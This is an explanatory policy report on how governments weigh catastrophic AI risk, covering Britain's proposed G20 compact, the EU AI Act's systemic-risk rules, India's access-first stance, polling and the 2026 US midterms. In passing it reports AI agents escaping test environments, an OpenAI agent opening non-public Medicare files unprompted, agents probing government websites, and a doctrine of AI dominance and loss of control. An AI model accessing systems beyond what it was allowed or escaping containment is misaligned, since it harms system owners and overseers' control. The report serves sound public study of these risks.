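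The last principle is public benefit. People should be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from "bad actors". Enikos reports that Burnham included it partly to avoid dwelling on doom. Governments without frontier companies may care about it most. It is the easiest principle to sign as long as it stays vague. But a serious promise to keep AI from bad actors would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, because their developers cannot choose who uses them.

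Burnham has not said which models the principles would apply to, or what test result should stop a company from releasing one. California defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, and American agencies have a classified threshold for cyberattacks, but governments have no common measure. He has not proposed a penalty either. The principles also do not address the pace of AI development, although he justified them by warning that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow. Amodei, the AI company head whom Burnham telephoned two days before the hearing, has gone further by asking for an American law that would make companies wait before they use a new model to improve the next one.

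British officials plan to start with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and to seek a formal agreement later, according to Enikos. AISI is to publish details of possible standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, which would give governments specific proposals to debate. But Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, expects fully developed standards to take years. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI, said the four principles need a great deal of work.

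### Can the G20 do it?

The G20 cannot compel anyone and works by consensus, so a single objection can keep a sentence out of its communiqués. It has still produced lasting institutions. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair it, hosted the London summit of April 2009 during the financial crisis, where leaders created the Financial Stability Board. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to write standards. These have no legal force of their own, but members agree to implement them and review one another's progress. Burnham hopes to repeat Brown's method, and a similar board would suit the compact.

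Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because in 2009 every leader in the room had already seen banks fail. The G20 has also just agreed to move in the opposite direction from Britain. Before a meeting of ministers in North Carolina in September 2026, American officials said they would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said every member endorsed the resulting Carolina Principles on 2 September. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that these non-binding guidelines favour rules for each sector and discourage new AI regulators.

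Lutnick's account implies that Britain, as a G20 member, endorsed that text less than three weeks before Burnham announced his plan for a global deal. The two positions are compatible if existing bodies such as AISI do the checking, but harder to reconcile if the job goes to a new international board or to the single British regulator that the human rights committee wants.

The G20 can also act without the United States. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 that linked AI to development and digital equity, and the United States took no part. But a compact adopted that way would lack the signature of the government with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

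As of 4 December 2026 the leaders had not met in Miami, and British officials expected little from the summit. Enikos reports that the agenda had no separate session on AI and that the officials thought the war in Ukraine would dominate. They planned to raise the four principles privately. Jonathan Black, who used to prepare G20 summits for British prime ministers, expected the detailed talks to start in 2027. Burnham has said that waiting until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to agree safeguards would be too late. If he is right about the speed of AI, the standards that governments and companies adopt in the spring will matter more than the signing ceremony at that summit.

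### Britain's leverage

Britain can lead on safeguards against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). In theory, China looks easier to win over, because Xi has called for AI to stay under human control since 2023. But he may prefer to pursue that aim through the organisation that China itself is building. Trump rejects international regulation of AI, so Burnham's best hope in Washington may be to present the compact as an extension of the White House Accord, which would probably mean giving up binding rules.

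The alternative is to start with willing countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. One person close to the British discussions told Politico that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. These countries build few frontier models, but their citizens buy access to such models, which gives the countries some bargaining power.

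Britain has not used its own share of that power. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. If it did, companies might release their models late in Britain or not at all, AISI could lose the goodwill it depends on, and Trump's officials might retaliate. But a British law on incident reports and outside testing would let other governments see how two of the four principles work in practice. It would also apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, whether or not the United States signs anything in Manchester.

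## Where do the European Union, India and other governments stand?

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a binding law on frontier models, and the European Commission, its executive, has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Few other governments have gone nearly as far. India's government cares more about who will get access to AI than about holding it back, and governments as a group leaned the same way when the United Nations consulted them in 2026.

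### How EU law defines the danger

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no category called catastrophic risk but covers it under "systemic risk", the danger that a highly capable general-purpose model will do widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk, because large-scale discrimination could qualify even if nobody died. According to ASIS International, an association of security managers, the European Commission's examples include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and models that escape human control.

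A model enters the category like this:

1. The developer adds up the computation it used for training. Above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single sums such as an addition or a multiplication, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities".
2. The developer must notify the Commission. It can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not amount to a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.
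3. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.
4. The Commission can change the threshold as hardware and training methods improve, without waiting for a new Act.

A data centre that performed 10^19 operations a second would pass the 10^25 threshold in under 12 days. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then made. Computation is easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. A company that found a way to train with less computation could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and the Commission would then have to notice and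 designate it.

### What companies must do

Companies with models in this category must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can rely on it to show that it obeys the Act, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that does not sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way, as Meta must after declining to sign that summer.

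Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each one, the company estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the model until it is. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that their methods will often have to match at least the state of the art. Military escalation is not one of the four risks, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

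The code shares a weakness with California's law in that the company first decides what counts as acceptable. But the Commission can disagree, and the code at least requires every signatory to examine loss of control.

A company must report within two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. As in California and New York, both periods start only when the company learns that its model was involved.

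It is unclear how much of the July attack on Hugging Face the Act would cover. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* shows that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. One of the two models OpenAI was testing was unreleased, so the company could argue that the law didn't cover it. The Commission could answer that signatories of the code promise to assess a model throughout its life, not only at release.

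### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish companies for ignoring them. Now it can demand documents, test a model or have independent experts test it, and require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

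The Commission's powers cover only the European market. If the Commission forced a company to withdraw a dangerous model, the company could keep running it in California, and agents running on it could still reach European networks. The threat of losing European customers might persuade a company to fix the model everywhere, but the company could instead release it only outside Europe.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, put the delay at 16 months. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most of these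 uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Tanner and colleagues note that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

The omnibus did not postpone the duties on models with systemic risk or the Commission's powers to enforce them. It did give a hospital that buys software to rank its patients 16 more months to comply with its own duties. Critics can fairly call the omnibus a retreat on discrimination and people's rights, but not on catastrophic risk.

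### How von der Leyen and Macron speak of the risk

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, backed the American companies' call to "pace the frontier" in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. Her main worry was hacking, and she said adversaries would soon have models that allowed it on a level nobody had thought possible, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She treated self-improving models as a separate danger and cited agents that had escaped their test environments. Reuters reported in Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) that she had backed a pause, but in the remarks it quotes she spoke only of slowing down and supporting the industry's own efforts.

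Her proposals were modest compared with the warning. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to a discussion, and to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, verification and early warning. The AI Act would not easily let her do more about speed, because it lets the Commission act on the risks of a particular model but not on the pace of research.

Europe would also lose less from a slowdown than the United States would, because it is behind and may even catch up. In the same speech, von der Leyen said that Europeans need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025. Her support may still be sincere, since Europeans are also exposed to attacks by models they did not build, but it is weaker evidence of alarm than the same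 words would be from a government with more to lose.

EU leaders held their first full discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave them a "stark message" about AI's potential to destroy the world, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. Von der Leyen said he had described the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI". She also relayed a comparison with medicines, which manufacturers must test intensively before use.

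Treating frontier models like medicines would go much further than the present law. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine in Europe, whereas an AI developer assesses its own model and can release it without permission. The EU would have to add a licensing requirement to the AI Act, and nobody in Dublin announced one. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said the leaders had not met to take decisions, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat despre*.

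Much of the meeting was about money. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, von der Leyen put the investment needed for "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more, and the leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027. InfoCom reports that António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, argued that the EU's experience with the AI Act equips it to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

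Speaking before Pope Leo XIV in Paris on 25 September, President Emmanuel Macron of France called for an international organisation on AI. According to Libertatea's *Emmanuel Macron a cerut crearea unei organizații internaționale pentru reglementarea AI*, he said that a few people should not control the most advanced models and decide for all of humanity, and that rapid progress should not make humans lose control. France has its own AI company, Mistral, so the concern about a few owners suits its industry as well as its principles.

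On 9 November Macron gathered about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online, and launched the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026). He announced "commitments from everyone" on three priorities. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports these as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers accountable. His post mentioned no deadline or penalty. Three weeks later, in London, Burnham proposed independent checks and incident reports, so the French and British governments now want much the same things from companies.

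Europeans may also be able to cooperate with Washington more than Trump's speeches suggest. *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, notes that the United States has stayed in an international network of AI testing bodies with eight other countries and the EU. The paper advises Europeans to speak to Americans about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children instead of "AI safety", which has become a partisan phrase.

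### India puts access first

India's position is clearest in the statement that Sibi George, a senior official at its foreign ministry, made to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, George (2025) accepted that AI brings risks as well as benefits, but said that governments should avoid "stigmatisation of technologies" and must not restrict access for development. He also announced the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, presenting it as a chance to show what AI could do for inclusive development.

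George was more specific about military AI than about any other risk. He said it posed ethical, legal and security challenges, and that India supported collective efforts to regulate it and had voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. At the same debate, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, also described military AI as a danger, warning that AI shortens the time for decisions and for diplomacy. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he said that in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles against another for the first time. George replied, without naming Pakistan, that responsible conduct applies to all of a state's policy, and accused the country of sponsoring terrorism under a nuclear shield.

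India's technology ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The ministry decided against a separate AI law for the time being and relies on existing laws and voluntary measures. The guidelines favour responsible innovation over cautious restraint when other things are equal. They list loss of control among the risks and recommend a national database of AI incidents, but they do not require frontier developers to do anything before releasing a model.

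India has understandable reasons to put access first. The UN panel estimates that countries other than the United States and China have about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. India therefore depends on foreign companies for much of the most capable AI, and a safety rule that limited exports would affect its hospitals and firms before anyone in California. The US government showed that this was a practical worry in the summer of 2026, when it held up foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Foreign suppliers also tightened their controls on nuclear technology after India's 1974 test. George did not mention this history, but it probably makes Indian diplomats quicker than most to suspect that a safety regime will divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not.

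Wider access to AI models can improve safety. A model that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, helps whoever gets it first, so a bank in Mumbai would be less safe without access. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because wider access gives more people dangerous help, and defences such as new vaccines take far longer to develop than software fixes.

### What governments told the United Nations

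India's position is common among governments. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, its organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire the computers, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first.

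The ranking shows that governments as a group want other things from the United Nations more than they want safety. Most countries have no frontier developer, and many have very little computing capacity. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa had 18% of the world's population and 1% of its data storage and processing capacity. A health minister in such a country can point to people who would benefit from AI now, whereas an engineered pandemic or a rogue system is a danger that foreign companies might cause later.

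But the ranking does not show that governments think catastrophe unlikely. A government can believe in the danger and still ask the UN for something else, either because it expects Washington and Beijing to deal with the danger or because it doubts the UN could. "Safety" in these discussions also covers biased or unreliable systems, so the other groups were not necessarily asking for action against catastrophe. A priority can also rank first without majority support. If 100 governments replied, and 40 put capacity-building first, 35 safety and 25 human oversight, capacity-building would rank first although 60 governments preferred something else.

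Governments that want AI capacity can also support rules. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Security Council for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding "such immense power", and Panama's foreign minister urgently called for international regulation. Many of these governments might support a binding agreement if it came with computing power and training.

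### Four more positions

South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, is binding but has a high threshold and low penalties. Officials identify high-performance systems by a mixture of computing scale, capability and effect on society, with about 10^26 FLOPs as the reference point, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a developer who trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs would face the EU's presumption but fall below the Korean reference point. Companies above it must assess and reduce risks over a system's life and keep a way of responding to accidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a large American company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first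 year.

President Lee Jae Myung's rhetoric on AI is stronger than South Korea's law. When he chaired the 2025 Security Council debate, he borrowed Hinton's description of AI as a cute tiger cub and said the cub might grow into "a predator that devours us" or a beloved companion. His government wants a large domestic AI industry, and the law's light penalties suit that aim.

Australia has accepted in principle that AI poses a catastrophic risk, but it has no binding rules for frontier models. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in September 2024 the government proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose instead to rely on existing laws and fund an AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million. Six months later, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the Medicare portal.

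Australia's criminal law on computer intrusion is hard to apply to that breach because it requires a person who intended the access, and nobody had told the agent to enter the system. Compulsory safeguards might not have prevented the breach, since the agent came from a foreign company. But a law could require any developer that sells AI in Australia to tell the government promptly when one of its agents enters an official system. Australia could pass such a law without taking a view on superintelligence.

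The United Arab Emirates combines very large investment with safety rules that a company wrote for itself. The company, G42, is developing a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. Its frontier framework concentrates on biological threats and cyberattacks, and increases scrutiny as a model's abilities pass set levels. GCSP counts this as a framework published by the UAE, although it is a company policy that G42 can rewrite whenever it likes, not a law. But the same family governs the country and leads the company, so the state could probably make G42 keep its promises. The state also hosts the computers, and could in principle cut off a dangerous system's power.

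Russia shows the least interest in catastrophic risk. According to the UN's summary of the 2025 debate, Russia's representative cited a forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy, and warned that it could take over nearly 40% of jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI, which India supported. Russia has few frontier models but a very large nuclear arsenal, so its absence would matter little to an agreement on training models and a great deal to one on AI in nuclear command.

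### The positions side by side

GCSP argues that governments are converging on four dangers: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code lists the same dangers, plus radiological and nuclear threats. The argument is fairly accurate about what officials are willing to write down, but less so about obligations, because GCSP counts voluntary frameworks and draft bills alongside laws in force.

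| Government | Catastrophic risks it officially accepts | Binding rules | Position on an international agreement | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | Wants to shape global standards; France wants a new organisation | November 2026 |
| India | Military AI, cyberattack, loss of control | None specific to frontier models | Supports shared standards that do not restrict access | November 2025 |
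| South Korea | General warnings, including the president's | AI Framework Act, with fines of up to about $20,000 | Led a Security Council debate on AI and signed the Bletchley Declaration | July 2026 |
| Australia | "Catastrophic" harm, in the Bletchley Declaration | None specific to frontier models | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | December 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | "Catastrophic" harm, in the Bletchley Declaration | None specific to frontier models; G42 has its own framework | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | July 2026 |
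| Russia | Stresses inequality and lost jobs instead | None specific to frontier models | Voted against the UN resolution on military AI | September 2025 |
| United States | Cyberattack and biological weapons; loss of control in the voluntary accord | No general federal law; California has one and New York's starts in January 2027 | Rejects international regulation but arranged a hotline with China | December 2026 |
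| China | Cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, military escalation | Filing before public launch, mainly about content; reports of serious network incidents | Supports global governance, partly through its own new organisation | November 2026 |
| Britain | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | None specific to frontier models | Seeks a G20 compact in November 2027 | December 2026 |

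## Why do governments with the same evidence disagree?

Governments disagree mostly because some have more to lose than others from slower AI development, and because some distrust international bodies whatever the subject. Differences in what they know matter less. Every government could read the two scientific reports of 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face made news around the world. Britain's testers see models that most countries' officials never see, but the US government can test frontier models too, and Trump still called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

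Two governments can agree on how dangerous AI is and still want different policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both think a slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%. A government with few AI companies would lose little by slowing down, while one whose stock market and economic growth depend on AI would lose a lot and might refuse. A refusal to slow down is therefore poor evidence of what a government believes about the risk.

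### Seven explanations

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Place in the technological race | Countries in front resist limits whoever governs them, and countries behind welcome limits |
| Economic dependence on AI | A government resists limits more as investment in AI grows |
| Ability to test models | Governments with strong testing bodies take the danger more seriously |
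| The leader's beliefs | Policy changes when a new leader arrives or the old one changes his mind |
| Attitude to international bodies | Governments that distrust these bodies on other subjects reject them on AI, but may still regulate at home |
| Public opinion and party politics | Policy moves towards what voters want, especially around elections |
| Lobbying | Policy moves towards what the best-funded companies ask for |

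### One country under two presidents

The United States led the world in AI under both Biden and Trump, so its lead cannot explain why its policy changed. The change was largest abroad, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). Biden's administration introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported, and was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024. Trump has threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, and his officials have lobbied against Europe's AI Act.

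Trump's attitude to international bodies explains the international side of US AI policy well, because it predates his interest in AI. In his first term he withdrew or moved to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council. His attitude explains much less about domestic policy, since a president who distrusts the United Nations could still regulate companies at home.

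Biden and Trump also differed less in policy than their speeches suggest. Biden's 2023 order put only light requirements on developers, and his officials expanded controls on chip exports and sought to exempt private companies from the Council of Europe treaty. Neither president limited how fast a company could train a model, plausibly because of the race with China.

Voters did not ask for the reversal. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023 (Fox News, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*). In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Party politics had some effect on the tone. Kraus notes that some Republicans believe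 "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy.

The amount of money in AI did change. Trump hardly mentioned AI in his 2024 campaign, but he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that deepfakes were dangerous enough to start a nuclear war. An administration official told Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, that Trump's interest grew when he saw that AI companies could promise far more investment than the $5 billion or $10 billion a big car company might. One anonymous official's account is weak evidence, but Trump has since said much the same. He told Time that he did not need to destroy an industry that was making America a lot of money, according to 24tv.ua's *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*.

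Policy then shifted again while Trump was still president. In spring 2026 his White House began planning the oversight of new models that became the June order. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot*, gave three reasons. Anthropic's Mythos had frightened security officials, other countries had begun writing their own rules, and David Sacks had lost his role as AI czar in March, though he went on arguing against regulation. The president, his party and the American lead had not changed, so they can't explain the shift. New evidence and the loss of an influential adviser probably both contributed, but they came too close together to tell how much each mattered.

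### Trump before and after the midterms

Between September and November 2026, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to saying it was manageable and he did not mind guardrails. New evidence is one possible cause, since OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed government websites. However, the disclosure seems to have made little impression on him. When Time asked about it, he asked who had hacked the sites and said they were not allowed to, 24tv.ua reports. Time's sources said that in early September aides had shown him polls on public worry about AI and he paid no attention.

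The election is a likelier cause. Trump gave his *60 Minutes* interview just after his party lost Congress, and he softened on immigration as well as AI, saying that some of his immigration policies had been "too tough" and that he was open to working with Democrats on legal status for some migrants. The following Monday he said "My policy hasn't changed" and ruled out any amnesty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In search of post-midterm message, Trump waffles on trusting election, immigration policy* (2026). Andronic (2026), in *Trump la 60 Minutes despre Ucraina, Iran și limitele schimbării de direcție*, found too little in the interview to announce a general change of direction. Trump's remark about guardrails looks more like a reaction to defeat than a new belief about the danger.

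Trump's officials went further than he did in preparing for AI risks. In November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. A leader's beliefs seem to explain what a government says better than they explain what its agencies prepare for.

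### Countries with no frontier developer

A country without a frontier developer has little to lose from a slowdown, which should make it favour limits. But it may also worry, as India does, about losing access to foreign models. Chatham House finds that this worry has made middle powers less keen on strict governance.

Neither effect explains why these countries differ from one another. Sierra Leone and Panama asked the Security Council for international rules, Australia dropped its plan for compulsory safeguards, and India put access first.

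France is a more useful case because it gained an AI developer. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister under Macron, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral", according to Kraus. Macron was president throughout and Trump had not yet returned to office, so neither a change of leader nor American pressure explains France's change in position. But ChatGPT also came out during this period, bringing a widespread fear of missing out, so Mistral may not have been the only cause.

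By November 2026 Macron was asking for independent public assessment of the most advanced models. France still had Mistral, but such a rule would mainly burden American companies, which fits the race explanation quite well.

The ability to test models seems to make officials more specific about the danger, but it doesn't seem to explain which governments pass binding laws. Britain has the best-funded testing institute and asks for an agreement on loss of control, but has no binding law on frontier models. The EU has such a law but no comparable institute. Budgets also limit what any government can learn. Chatham House notes that Britain's initial £100 million for the institute, spread over two years, was less than the major companies spend in a week.

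### Different answers to the same appeal

Governments had to react within days when Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. Two days later Trump blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. China's spokesman neither accepted nor refused a slowdown, von der Leyen backed one, and by the end of the month Burnham was offering Britain as a broker.

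The answers roughly follow each government's place in the AI race and its economic stake. Shares slipped on the morning of Trump's post because investors feared that companies would need fewer chips and buildings. According to a CNN analysis summarised by Enikos, Trump's motives include the markets, growth, rivalry with China and a dislike of regulation. The analysis adds that he tends to call a problem a "hoax" when it conflicts with his priorities, as with climate change, because a fake problem creates no duty to act.

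This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Amodei's plan treated China as a rival, so Beijing had reasons to object whatever it thought of the danger. The governments that welcomed the appeal also tend to like international institutions, which could explain their answers equally well.

Lobbying, in its simplest form, explains the US position poorly. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all asked for limits, and Trump refused. Enikos reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. But investors such as Marc Andreessen were paying to prevent regulation. Because rich companies and donors were on both sides, almost any decision by Trump would have pleased some of them, which makes the lobbying explanation very hard to test.

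### What the public thinks

The American public worries about AI more than its president does. In the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 23% of 1,000 people surveyed nationwide in August 2026 said Trump had handled AI well and 57% said poorly, 7 points worse than in March. The share answering "not well at all", the harshest option, rose from 36% to 43%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in November found 26% approving and 56% disapproving, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

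Few polls ask about catastrophe directly, but one for ABC News and the Washington Post did, surveying 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). The pollsters gave people a list of harms to rate, so the poll does not show how many worry about extinction unprompted.

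Answers to broader questions depend a good deal on wording and timing:

- Between 27 February and 3 March, 57% of 1,000 registered voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).
- In April, 43% of 1,001 registered voters had a favourable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavourable one, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.
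- In the first days of October, opinion was almost even, at 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). A month earlier it had been 42% to 51%.
- Between 6 and 9 November, 52% of Americans wanted the new Congress to focus on regulating AI and 19% did not, according to Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump*. Health care costs (67%) and ending the war in Iran (62%) ranked higher.

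Even among Republicans, 54% said in an ABC poll that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. If public opinion drove policy, Washington would have acted much earlier and done much more.

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of adults in the United States and Australia were more concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea. Yet South Korea has a national law on high-performance AI, and the United States and Australia do not. The question covered AI in general, so the answers are only a rough measure of how much people fear a catastrophe.

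### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI mattered in November's elections, mostly because of data centres. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and sided against the industry in all but one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that a similar share called data centres a major factor, but that they were not the most crucial issue.

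When the UMass researchers asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, about 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, 13% a general distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility bills. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use without having any view on loss of control of AI.

In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the same researchers reported that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. An association between two answers given in August cannot show that data centres decided seats in November. In The Straits Times' *Trump approval holds near career low at 32%, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, Reuters attributed the Republican defeat to the war in Iran and the resulting rise in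 fuel prices.

Two rival funding networks spent well over $110 million in the 2026 US midterms. Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's candidates won more often largely because many of them held safe seats. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz as donors to Leading the Future.

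The spending achieved less than the donors probably hoped. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

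The election may still change policy. Scott Wiener, the architect of California's law, will sit in the House, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology companies many subpoenas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*. But in the ABC poll, 49% of people trusted neither party on AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% trusted the Republicans more.

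### Three doctrines about the future of AI

Governments may also differ because they expect different things of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' views into three groups, according to whether the experts expect AI to become powerful enough to overturn the world's economic and military order and, if so, whether its builders will keep control of it.

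**Dominance** is the view of people who answer yes to both questions. In their view, AI systems will take over AI research, so even a small lead will widen until nobody can catch up. The leader will then develop weapons that can disable every rival's defences at little cost. Whoever builds superintelligence first can stop all other AI programmes and keep power indefinitely.

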